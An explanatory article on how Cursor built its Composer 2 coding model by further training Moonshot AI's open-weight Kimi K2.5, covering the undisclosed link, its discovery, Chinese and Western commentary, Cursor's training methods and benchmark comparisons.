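# Chinese open-weight models as the base of Cursor's Composer 2

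## Cursor, Kimi K2.5 and how the link between them came out

Composer 2 is an AI model for programming that the American company Cursor released on 19 March 2026. Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download less than two months earlier. Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 in its launch announcement, but a user discovered the connection within hours. Commentators in China and abroad drew broad conclusions from the episode, mainly that Chinese models now shape AI worldwide and that adapting an existing model quickly has come to matter more than training one from scratch.

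### The companies

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing software code, with AI models built in. Its maker, Anysphere Inc. of San Francisco, is commonly called Cursor too. A user describes a change in ordinary words, and the model edits files, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. Models that work this way are called coding agents. Cursor's first assistant dates from 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). By the launch of Composer 2, the company claimed more than a million daily users, and investors had valued it at $29.3 billion the previous November, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). It also had around 50,000 business customers and was negotiating a new funding round at a valuation of roughly $50 billion,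 according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

Cursor had long relied on other companies' models, notably Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and by 2026 both suppliers were selling coding agents to the same developers. Cursor paid them by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that a model reads and writes. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic could heavily subsidise the computing inside its own product, Claude Code, while Cursor paid full price. Cursor reportedly estimated that one $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could use about $5,000 of computing. Cursor's own consumer subscriptions were losing money, and the company depended on its contracts with businesses.

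Having a model under its own control would ease that squeeze, and the price differences make Cursor's motive fairly clear. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2. Anthropic charged ten times as much for Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 and $25, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 started at $2.50 and $15. On 14 August 2026, Cursor announced that Elon Musk's SpaceX had acquired it (Cursor, 2026). The price was $60 billion, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026).

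Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models and runs a chatbot of the same name. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), VentureBeat reported. In July 2025 the company shifted its focus to coding and agents, according to Caixin Global (2026). In January 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $4.8 billion, about a sixth of Cursor's, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). Four months later it raised $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

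Fireworks AI, an American inference provider, was the intermediary between the two. Inference providers run models on their own computers for other companies. Fireworks hosts Kimi K2.5 and sells access to it, but did not develop it. Cursor was one of several routes by which the model reached American users. Microsoft also offers it on Fireworks' machines, through the model catalogue entry *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

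### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token in a text. In pretraining, or training from scratch, the parameters start out random and the model processes trillions of tokens of text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average error. Pretraining is the broadest stage of training, and the resulting model can serve as a base model, the starting point for another developer's training.

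Continued pretraining means pretraining an existing model further, usually on data from one field. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this with Kimi K2.5, using a mix of data dominated by code. Cursor used most of the computing at this stage to train on passages of 32,000 tokens. It then ran a shorter phase with passages of 256,000 tokens, to accustom the model to long inputs such as large codebases, followed by a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples.

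Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug, instead of on text to copy. The model makes several attempts, and the training system scores each one and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Cursor's version compares each score with the average for all attempts at the same task. If a model succeeds once in four attempts, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so the success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Cursor ran the attempts in environments that imitate real sessions in its editor, with the same tools its users have.

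Cursor's own cluster updated the parameters, while Fireworks used machines in the United States and Europe to run the copies of the model that attempted the tasks. After every training step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the differences from the previous version, which came to a few gigabytes.

Adaptation here means any training a developer adds to a base model it did not pretrain, whether continued pretraining, fine-tuning or RL. It can be light or very heavy, so the term does not indicate how much of the finished model is that developer's work.

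### What Moonshot published

Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.4 keep the parameters on machines they control, and customers send text in and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify under the terms of a licence. Most people, and Moonshot itself, call such models "open-source", but in software that term traditionally implies that outsiders also get the material needed to rebuild the program.

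Kimi K2.5 does not meet that standard. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) records published weights and a research paper, but it lists no training data and notes that Moonshot's code repository contains no training code. The weights were enough for Cursor to continue training the model, but nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the original training or inspect what went into it. A model built on open weights need not be open itself. Moonshot's licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, allows commercial use, and Cursor offered Composer 2 through its own editor without publishing the weights.

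Kimi K2.5 is itself built on an earlier model, Kimi K2. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in his weblog post *Kimi K2.5* that Moonshot released Kimi K2, a text-only model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025 and a version with added reasoning abilities in November. K2.5 followed on 27 January 2026. Moonshot AI's release announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes it as Kimi K2 with continued pretraining on about 15 trillion further tokens of mixed images and text. This continued pretraining was general and large enough to add vision to the model, whereas Cursor's was specialised in code.

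Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The router makes a new choice at each of these layers, so one sentence may pass through a great many experts. Using only a few experts at a time brings the computing needed per token closer to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the experts still have to be held in memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about a terabyte. Anyone may download Kimi K2.5, but few can run it on their own equipment, which leaves a large market for hosting companies like Fireworks.

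Moonshot presented the model as a strong coder and as an agent that could split a job among up to 100 copies of itself. In the company's own tests, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on several benchmarks and came within a few percentage points of the leading closed models on most others, SiliconANGLE reported. Those comparisons were with January's models, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 by the time Cursor launched Composer 2.

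### From suspicion to acknowledgement

Questions about the origin of Cursor's models began before Composer 2. When Cursor released the first Composer on 29 October 2025, it wrote at length about its RL and training infrastructure. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, noted that Cursor had not said whether it trained the model from scratch or started from an existing open-weight model "such as something from Qwen or GLM", which are both Chinese model families. When someone on the forum Hacker News asked Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor, he answered, "Our primary focus is on RL post-training." Rush did deny a different rumour, that an earlier Cursor preview model had come from Musk's company xAI. His evasive answer is weak evidence and does not establish which base the first Composer had, but it shows that by March 2026 Cursor had already been asked the question in public and had chosen not to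 answer it.

Secondary accounts of the following March differ on some points, partly because of time zones. At 15:00 UTC on Thursday 19 March, Bloomberg still described the launch as planned for that day. It was then 8 a.m. in San Francisco and 11 p.m. in Beijing, so for readers in China most of the story happened on the 20th.

Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, called the model "frontier-level at coding", gave its prices, and listed its scores on three benchmarks beside those of two earlier Composers. It credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run, which provides a far stronger base" for RL. It did not mention Kimi, Moonshot or any outside model. A specialist could have inferred from the word "continued" that Cursor had started from an existing model, and two days later the blogger deepakness wrote in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* that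 Cursor had clearly not trained the model from scratch. Most readers would have had no reason to think that the existing model belonged to another company.

The interviews around the launch were arguably more misleading than the omission. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, told Bloomberg that the company had trained the model exclusively on code data, and added, "It won't help you do your taxes." That could describe Cursor's own share of the training, although according to the technical report even that data was only predominantly code. It can't be true of the whole model, because Moonshot had already trained the base on trillions of tokens of general text and images.

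Within hours of the launch, according to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn on X sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that records what passes between an application and the internet. One outgoing request contained the name of the model Cursor was calling: `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Much of the name is readable. Anysphere is Cursor's legal name, "k2p5" is K2.5 with a "p" for the point, "rl" is reinforcement learning, "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch, and "fast" matches the quicker variant that Cursor had made the default. "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," Fynn wrote, in a post that drew 2.6 million views. Fynn added that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

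A label like this is good evidence of which model Composer 2 was built on, since engineers tend to name internal versions after what they are, but it is poor evidence of how much work was done on top of that model. By saying "just", Fynn ignored the continued pretraining that Cursor had announced. Elon Musk replied that it was indeed Kimi 2.5, which drew attention to the claim but added no evidence. He had no announced connection with Cursor at the time, as the company dates its partnership with SpaceXAI to April.

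Several Moonshot employees then posted that Cursor had not asked the company for a licence, but later deleted the posts. The Decoder credits Kimi employees with the discovery, while VentureBeat credits Fynn in a more detailed account that includes the method and the exact identifier. The two accounts could both be partly right if the employees ran their own checks after Fynn's post. According to deepakness, Cursor contacted Moonshot privately before the posts were deleted. This is one blogger's reconstruction, though it fits what happened next.

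On 20 March Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor, writing, "We are proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It added in a note below that Cursor used the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor acknowledged the link in steps. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, first posted a clarification whose main text, according to deepakness, did not name Kimi. When users pressed him, he confirmed the base model and quoted Moonshot's note. He also said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the finished model came from the base. Sanger called it "a miss" that the launch post had left Kimi out and promised to do better with the next model. The Decoder carried both men's statements in an update on 21 March, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*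 (2026) summarized the affair on 23 March.

Cursor named its base model in full only in the technical report, which gives Kimi K2.5's parameter counts and a citation. The launch page now mentions that report, but the disclosure appears to have come after the launch, because the report's reference list includes a web page accessed on 24 March, five days later.

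## What commentators in China and abroad concluded

By the time Cursor published its technical report, commentators had been arguing about Composer 2 for days. Some saw it as a Chinese success, and others as a case of concealment. A few saw it as a warning about the state of American open-weight models, while many engineers thought Cursor had done nothing unusual apart from keeping quiet about it. Most outlets combined two or more of these views.

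### Delangue's post

The broadest conclusions came from Clément Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for publishing and downloading open-weight models. He posted them in March, soon after the link to Kimi became public:

1. Open source is the greatest enabler of competition.
2. Chinese open source is the biggest force shaping the global AI stack.
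3. The frontier is about who adapts, fine-tunes and productizes fastest.

The "stack" is the set of layers behind a finished AI service, from chips and data centres through models to applications. To productize a model is to turn it into something people can use and will pay for. The conclusion is therefore that the frontier lies in adapting a model and building a product around it, both quickly.

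In his March post, Delangue described the frontier as a race to adapt and sell models, which a company could win with a model that is merely close to the best. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models in existence, and Cursor used it that way when it called Composer 2 "frontier-level at coding". Delangue did the same in August 2026, when he told CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models" and might start to dominate at the frontier by the end of that year or in the next, as Quartz (2026) reported. That remark makes sense only if the frontier is a level of capability at which Chinese developers did not yet lead. Anyone who applies the usual meaning to the March post will take away a stronger claim, that a developer can now reach the highest level of capability without pretraining a model.

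Delangue has a commercial interest in all three conclusions, because Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and gains when companies build on them instead of buying access to closed ones. On 3 February, before Cursor's launch, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) completed a three-part series on China's open-source community since the "DeepSeek Moment" of January 2025, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention. Delangue's opinion still deserves attention, since the host of a model library can see what developers download. But one company's choice of base model is weak evidence for a claim about the whole world, and he probably held that view already.

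Chinese media quickly picked up Delangue's post. On 21 March the financial news service Wallstreetcn reported his statement that Chinese open-source models had become the greatest force shaping the global AI stack. The article, *Cursor's self-developed new model surpasses Opus 4.6* (2026), credits him by name but omits his point about adapting and productizing. Similar phrases in other Chinese reports from those days may well come from the same post, so they should not count as independent confirmation of it.

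### A Chinese success

Some of the Chinese press coverage focused on Elon Musk. The *Securities Times*, a financial newspaper, ran an article on 21 March that a Sina account reposted in July: 硬核半导 (2026), *“这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* ("'This is Kimi'! Musk shoots up the trending list, twice praising Chinese AI company Moonshot AI"). The article briefly described Composer 2 as fine-tuned from Kimi K2.5, then turned to Musk's other remarks about Chinese developers. On 16 March Moonshot had published a report on Attention Residuals, a new way of passing information between the layers of a model. In a test on a 48-billion-parameter model, the method made training 1.25 times as efficient. Musk called it "Impressive work from Kimi", and the Kimi account replied that his rockets were not bad either. He had also admired the "intelligence density" of small models in Alibaba's Qwen family, and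 had responded to ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 with "It's happening fast".

The headline seems to count Musk's reply about Composer 2 as one of the two compliments to Moonshot, but that reply identified a model without praising it. His actual compliments concern the quality of Chinese research, which is different from its influence, since a model can impress competitors without anyone outside China building on it. Of the four cases in the article, only Composer 2 involves a foreign company building on a Chinese model.

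Other Chinese commentary was harsher. Deep News' *Silicon Valley Giant Caught Using Chinese AI Model, Musk Exposes the Truth*, which appeared in English translation around 31 March, called the affair a "dramatic exposure of model misappropriation". It put Cursor's valuation at $350 billion, about twelve times investors' last valuation of the company. The charge of misappropriation is also unsound, because Moonshot, the one party with standing to complain, had already said the arrangement was authorized.

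XinGPT published a gentler version, *Your AI programming assistant might be based on a Chinese model*, on 24 March. It told programmers that what felt like Silicon Valley's most advanced technology might be built on a Chinese model they had never heard of. According to a note on the article, Anthropic's Claude, an American model, produced all of it, including the choice of topic. The article may still be accurate, but automated pieces like it increase the amount of commentary without increasing the number of people who have thought about the question.

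The idea of Chinese influence also predated Composer 2. After Cursor and its competitor Windsurf released coding models in the autumn of 2025, KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* described China's AI ecosystem as quickly "reshaping the global landscape". It listed American companies that had begun to offer Chinese models, including the chipmaker Cerebras and the hosting company Together AI.

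KrASIA traced the trend partly to distrust between American model developers and the startups that depend on them. When OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to buy Windsurf, Anthropic immediately cut off Windsurf's access to its models. A supplier cannot cut off a company that has already downloaded the model's weights. In Cursor's case, though, the word "found" was stronger than the public evidence supported, because Cursor did not confirm a Chinese base for any of its models until Composer 2.

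By November 2026 the tone in China had changed. 快科技's *吃中国AI的饭还要砸锅 马斯克旗下编程工具Cursor宣布淘汰中国大模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology news service, accused Cursor in its headline of eating Chinese AI's food and then smashing the pot. The headline also said Cursor had announced that it was phasing out Chinese models, but Cursor had told the US Congress that it was looking into gradually giving up Chinese open-weight models, with no fixed date. On Composer 2 itself, 快科技 was more measured than Deep News had been in March. It acknowledged that the model contained Cursor's own technology and data, and argued that without a Chinese base the company would have spent far more money and time. This argument explains how a base model can influence a product by sparing the next developer most of the expense, even if that developer's own work is substantial.

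### Concealment

Chinese critics called what Cursor had done *taoke* (套壳), a dismissive term for putting a new name on someone else's model. It literally means "putting on a shell" and is often translated as "wrapping". Wallstreetcn used the term in a headline, and the technology site QbitAI mocked Cursor in the same terms. It also opens the title of a 21 March blog post by the programmer Ruan Yifeng, 阮 (2026), *套壳中国大模型撑起500亿美元估值* ("Wrapping a Chinese model props up a $50 billion valuation").

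Taken strictly, the word means that Cursor did no further training, but Wallstreetcn did not use it that strictly. Below the mocking headline, it judged that Cursor's technical work had value of its own. It described in some detail a method for training the model to pause during a long task, summarize its progress and continue from the summary.

Ruan focused more on what engineers could learn from the affair. He said they can check which model a product uses by intercepting its requests, as Fynn had done. When choosing a tool, they should examine the licence and the real cost rather than rely on claims of in-house development, which vendors use to support high valuations. He also noted that commercial users of modified open models must comply with any disclosure terms, and that Cursor had avoided the risk of infringement by getting its rights through Fireworks.

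English-language headlines also emphasised secrecy. VentureBeat published *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, and The Decoder's headline used the word "quietly". TechCrunch published *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot AI's Kimi* on 22 March, and eWeek's headline a day later also used "admits". VentureBeat was concerned mainly with Cursor's image. The company had presented Composer 2 as evidence that it was a serious research lab and more than an editor wrapped around another company's model, and had then been "caught with its provenance showing". TechCrunch also raised the model's nationality, remarking that building on a Chinese model "feels particularly fraught right now".

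Chinese and American reporters found the same fault in the launch but saw different harms in it. The Chinese critics said Cursor had passed off Chinese work as its own. The American outlets were more concerned that customers and investors might have wanted to know about the base model, particularly because it came from China. The two groups' coverage was most similar on money. Wallstreetcn reported that the affair had put pressure on Cursor during its talks with investors, and Ruan's title included the valuation under discussion.

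Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, and many anonymous users criticised Cursor's lack of candour. One Reddit commenter, quoted by Wallstreetcn, wondered how many "proprietary models" were really fine-tuned open models "with a logo slapped on". Another argued that every investor knew Cursor was not building its own foundation model, and that the company should have been honest from the start.

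This criticism is the best-supported conclusion anyone drew in March, since Sanger conceded the omission, but it is also the narrowest. Cursor owed its users the name of the base model however much or little it had added, so the omission has no bearing on how much Chinese models influence AI or how much adaptation matters.

### American weakness or ordinary engineering

In *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, a post dated 23 March, the American venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) focused more on Cursor's options than on its conduct. He noted that Composer 2 came close to the best models at an eighth of the price, and that Cursor's editor is also built on open-source software, Microsoft's VS Code. He concluded that open source lets startups compete with established companies, a point Delangue also made.

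Tunguz also saw a problem for the United States. A company that wanted to copy Cursor's approach with an American base model would struggle, because American developers release strong open-weight models less often and the available ones are older. Cursor had chosen the much newer Kimi K2.5 over GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Tunguz asked whether the next base model of this kind would be American.

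On this reading, Cursor's choice was practical and had no political meaning for the company itself. Cursor's own explanation is compatible with that. Sanger said that the company had compared several base models and that Kimi K2.5 "proved to be the strongest", Wallstreetcn reported. His statement supports Tunguz's conclusion about American open models more directly than their release dates do, because a newer model is not always better. Delangue and Tunguz both stood to gain from enthusiasm about open models, Delangue as a host and Tunguz as an investor in startups. But Delangue celebrated an ecosystem that happens to be led from China, whereas Tunguz wanted American developers to catch up.

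Many engineers found none of this remarkable. Yuchen Jin and Yam Peleg, both well-known commentators on AI development, saw no scandal in building on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publicly took the same view. In congratulating Cursor, it credited "Cursor's continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" and called the result "the open model ecosystem we love to support" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence expects others to build on them. An essay on the Chinese business site 36Kr likewise treated the affair calmly, as an example of how model supply chains work.

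Programmers debated the point on the forum Hacker News, where mirzap opened a thread called *Cursor Composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL* on 20 March. One commenter objected that the whole company lived by "packaging open source and reselling it", and gave VS Code as an example, which Tunguz had cited in Cursor's favour. The commenter also mocked posts on X claiming that a team of 50 had just beaten Anthropic. Others answered that all software is built this way. That is a reasonable defence of reuse, but it doesn't support the claim about the team of 50. A small team that starts from a trillion-parameter model is building on a much larger effort, so any comparison of its budget with Anthropic's has to include Moonshot's as well.

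According to Wallstreetcn, Windsurf, a direct competitor, announced that it would offer Kimi K2.5 to its users free for a week to draw away Cursor's customers. Windsurf evidently believed that Moonshot's name would attract programmers, which makes it harder to argue that Cursor had to hide the name to sell its product. Such offers are aimed at individual programmers, though, and large businesses may have been more cautious.

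Several participants also said where they thought the value of a coding product lay. A commenter on the Hacker News thread, who built software connecting models to data, said it was in "the integration layer, not the model". One opinion that Wallstreetcn collected was that Cursor's lasting advantage was the data it had gathered from developers solving tasks in its editor. Delangue stressed speed. All three views play down pretraining, but the first implies that the company with the best integration will win, the second the one with the most users, and the third the one that can adapt a new base model before its competitors do.

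### The two main claims as arguments

Commentators made two claims that reach well beyond Cursor. One is that Chinese open-weight models shape AI worldwide. The other is that adapting a model quickly and turning it into a product now matters more than training one from scratch. Nobody made a full argument for either claim in March, and both depend on premises that the Composer 2 case does not establish.

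The influence claim can be put like this:

1. Cursor, an American company with a large number of users, chose a Chinese open-weight model as the base for its own main model.
2. Many other developers outside China make the same choice.
3. A base model strongly affects what the finished product can do, what it costs and how its developer builds it.
4. Therefore, Chinese open-weight models shape AI worldwide.

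Composer 2 shows that Cursor built on a Chinese open-weight model, but it is only one example of a developer doing so. Showing how widespread the practice is would require knowing how many other developers do the same and how much people use their products. Lists of companies like KrASIA's provide only a start. Delangue's claim that Chinese open source is the biggest force shaping the AI stack needs still more evidence, because Chinese open source would have to outweigh every other influence, including closed American models and the makers of AI chips.

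The adaptation claim takes more steps:

1. Composer 2 performs close to the level of the best coding models.
2. Cursor reached that level within two months of Kimi K2.5's release, without pretraining a model of its own.
3. Cursor's training and product account for more of this success than the quality of the base does.
4. Strong base models will remain available to anyone, soon after their developers finish them.
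5. The rest of AI resembles coding in these respects.
6. Therefore, leadership in AI now depends more on adapting models quickly and making products from them than on pretraining.

Robinson said that Cursor would also pretrain models from scratch in future, which suggests the company did not fully accept the conclusion. The premise about availability depends on other companies continuing to pay for pretraining and give away the resulting models.

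Delangue's two arguments about Composer 2 are also in tension. The more of its success that comes from Cursor's own training, the less Kimi K2.5 shaped it, and the weaker it is as an example of Chinese influence. Both arguments can still be true, since a product may need a good base and a great deal of further work. But Composer 2 is strong evidence for both only if Kimi K2.5 was hard to replace and Cursor's additions still made most of the difference.

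## How much of Composer 2 comes from Kimi K2.5

Cursor's technical report shows how the company chose Kimi K2.5 and what its own training added. Readers can also use it to partly check Fynn's "just" and Lee Robinson's claim that only a quarter of the computing came from the base.

### What "built on" means

Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, meaning that its training started from Kimi K2.5's trained parameters. Kimi K2.5 was built on Kimi K2 in the same way. The term "built on" applies regardless of how much further training followed.

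A renamed model has the same parameters as the original, so any difference users notice comes from the instructions and tools around it. In a light fine-tune, the developer trains the model further, but only briefly, often on a few thousand examples, to adjust its tone, its output format or one narrow skill. A developer who trains a model from scratch may copy another model's published design, down to the number of experts, but the design contains nothing that the other model learned.

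According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor updated all of the model's parameters during RL, after a separate stage of continued pretraining. The finished model has the same size and architecture as Kimi K2.5. The only part that Cursor says it started from random weights is a set of extra layers that predict several tokens ahead, so that the main model can check the predictions together and produce text faster. These layers don't improve the model's programming ability.

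Cursor began its own training with a model that already worked as a coding agent. Moonshot AI had released the post-trained version of Kimi K2.5, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks that included coding and tool use.

Composer 2 is therefore not a wrapper in the strict sense, which would only pass requests to another company's model, as Cursor's editor once did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Critics who used the word loosely meant that someone else's model supplies most of Composer 2's ability. Judging that claim requires estimating how much of the ability comes from Kimi K2.5.

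### How Cursor chose the base

Cursor published a comparison of three open-weight candidates, all Chinese: Kimi K2.5, Zhipu AI's GLM-5, and DeepSeek V3.2. It says these were among "several" models it evaluated, so it may have tried others, but it published no results for an American open-weight model.

Cursor compared the models on three of its own tests. FreshBench measures programming knowledge. Cursor built its questions from moments when an earlier Composer had needed to search the web or read a library's source code, and checked the answers. The second test, state tracking, requires a model to reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The score is the average number of characters by which the answer is off.

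The third test uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average error per token, where the error is −log *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Cursor used its private codebase as the text because the candidate models were unlikely to have seen it in training. It published the sum of the errors over the whole codebase instead of the perplexity. The sum is better for comparing models that split text into tokens differently, because an average per token depends on the split.

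| Candidate | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Total error on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

Kimi K2.5 came first on knowledge and second to DeepSeek V3.2 on the other two tests, with DeepSeek's total error about 15% lower. This is hard to reconcile with Sanger's (2026) post, which called Kimi K2.5 the strongest based on "perplexity-based evals". Sanger may have had other evaluations in mind, but Kimi K2.5 did not come first on the one perplexity test that Cursor published. The technical report more cautiously attributes the choice to generally strong performance and other considerations, such as how efficiently Kimi K2.5 ran on Cursor's systems.

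Cursor did not consider coding-agent benchmarks when choosing a base model, because it had found that RL could drastically change a model's abilities as an agent. In Cursor's own runs, GLM-5 beat Kimi K2.5 on those benchmarks, scoring 42.7 against 36.0 on CursorBench and 59.6 against 47.3 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor still chose Kimi K2.5, which knew more about programming. It seems to have mainly wanted knowledge and low running costs from the base model, and it expected to train the agent's behaviour itself.

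The comparison also suggests that Kimi K2.5 was replaceable, at least by another Chinese model. Cursor wrote that all three candidates did "quite well". But Cursor has not reported building a Composer on DeepSeek V3.2, so it is unknown whether one would have been as good as Composer 2.

### What continued pretraining added

Cursor's first stage of training was meant to deepen the model's knowledge of code before it was trained on tasks. During this stage, the model's error on Cursor's own codebase fell "log-linearly", which means that each doubling of the training reduced the error by about the same amount. Each further reduction therefore took more training than the last.

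A lower prediction error helps Cursor only if it leads to a better agent after RL. Cursor tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. It made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same brief fine-tuning and the same RL training. The versions with a lower error before RL earned higher rewards after it. Rush wrote in the company's summary, *A technical report on Composer 2*, that better base knowledge was "reliably translating into a better agent".

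"Reliably" is a strong word for a result from three versions of one small model, but other research points the same way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied small models across many combinations of pretraining and RL. It found that pretraining error predicted pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and predicted it better for larger *k*. This matters because RL can only reinforce a solution that the model sometimes finds.

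The Qwen experiment supports Cursor's claim that continued pretraining was worth the expense, but it is also evidence that what a model knows before RL carries through to the final model. Most of what Composer 2 knew at that point came from Moonshot. But the relationship holds between versions of a single model, and Cursor evidently did not rely on it to rank different models, or it would have chosen DeepSeek V3.2.

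### What reinforcement learning added

In the second stage, RL, Cursor worked to make its simulated editor sessions realistic. The model could edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a complete set of programming tools and a browser. Cursor also ran a separate copy of its production servers so that tools that depend on them would behave as they do for customers. It filtered the machines' internet traffic to prevent the model's actions from affecting anything outside.

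Cursor never trained on the same task twice. It picked harder tasks more often as training went on, judging difficulty by how many steps and how much reasoning earlier attempts had taken.

The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice. Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits that annoy users, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It added some of these terms during training, in response to the model's behavior. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. It also tended to rely on the command line and neglect its other tools.

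A further penalty discouraged slow work. If *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, the penalty is

C(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. Cursor did not publish the values it used. With *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, chosen here for illustration, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, but 3 more units after the first 99 cost only about 0.3. The model therefore has a strong reason to finish easy jobs quickly and little reason to hurry on a job that takes hundreds of steps anyway. Cursor found that the penalty taught it some efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

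When the model paused during a long job to summarize its progress, Cursor gave the final reward to everything in the chain, including the summaries. A summary that lost a vital detail therefore tended to get a low score along with the failed attempt.

Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill is new. Some hold that RL mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. If so, the ability was already in the base model and Cursor's training brought it out. In that case, the average score should rise during training while the best-of-*K* score, which counts a task as solved if any of *K* attempts succeeds, stays flat. Cursor found that both rose, and Rush concluded that the model was probably "learning new solution paths".

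The result counts against the simplest version of the sceptical view, but it does not rule the view out. A solution that the base finds once in ten thousand attempts is unlikely to show up in a small sample, so it will look new when RL makes it common. Cursor's curves also begin after continued pretraining, so they do not compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot released it.

### The scores

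Cursor tested Composer 2 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of real bugs from open-source projects in several programming languages. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains a wide range of command-line tasks. Cursor built the third, CursorBench, with tasks from its own engineers' sessions in the editor.

In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains in two lines that a job reported failure although its later attempts had succeeded. The agent has to search the code and server logs that contain misleading warnings to find that a build tool mistranslated one line of the program. The median CursorBench description is 390 characters long, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench sets. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the average CursorBench solution changes 352 lines across eight files.

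The table gives results from Cursor's own runs where available. Scores in brackets are those published by the models' developers. The harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can change a score by many points. For Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, the first number comes from the benchmark's official leaderboard, where the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

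| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 (77.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 was close to the best closed models of March 2026, but GPT-5.4 beat it on all three tests. Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, but on Terminal-Bench it did so only if one uses the lower of Opus's two scores.

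Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 varies widely by test. On CursorBench it is 25.3 points. On Terminal-Bench it is 14.4 points in Cursor's harness, or 10.9 using Moonshot's published score for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual it is 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, or 0.7 using Moonshot's score, and the technical report calls the two models' performance there "similar".

Neither method is quite fair. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own harness, but Kimi K2.5 was not trained with those tools, so a comparison there partly measures familiarity with Cursor's software. Moonshot chose the test conditions for its own published scores. At most, the SWE-bench results suggest that Cursor made the model somewhat better at fixing well-described bugs, and the improvement may be very small.

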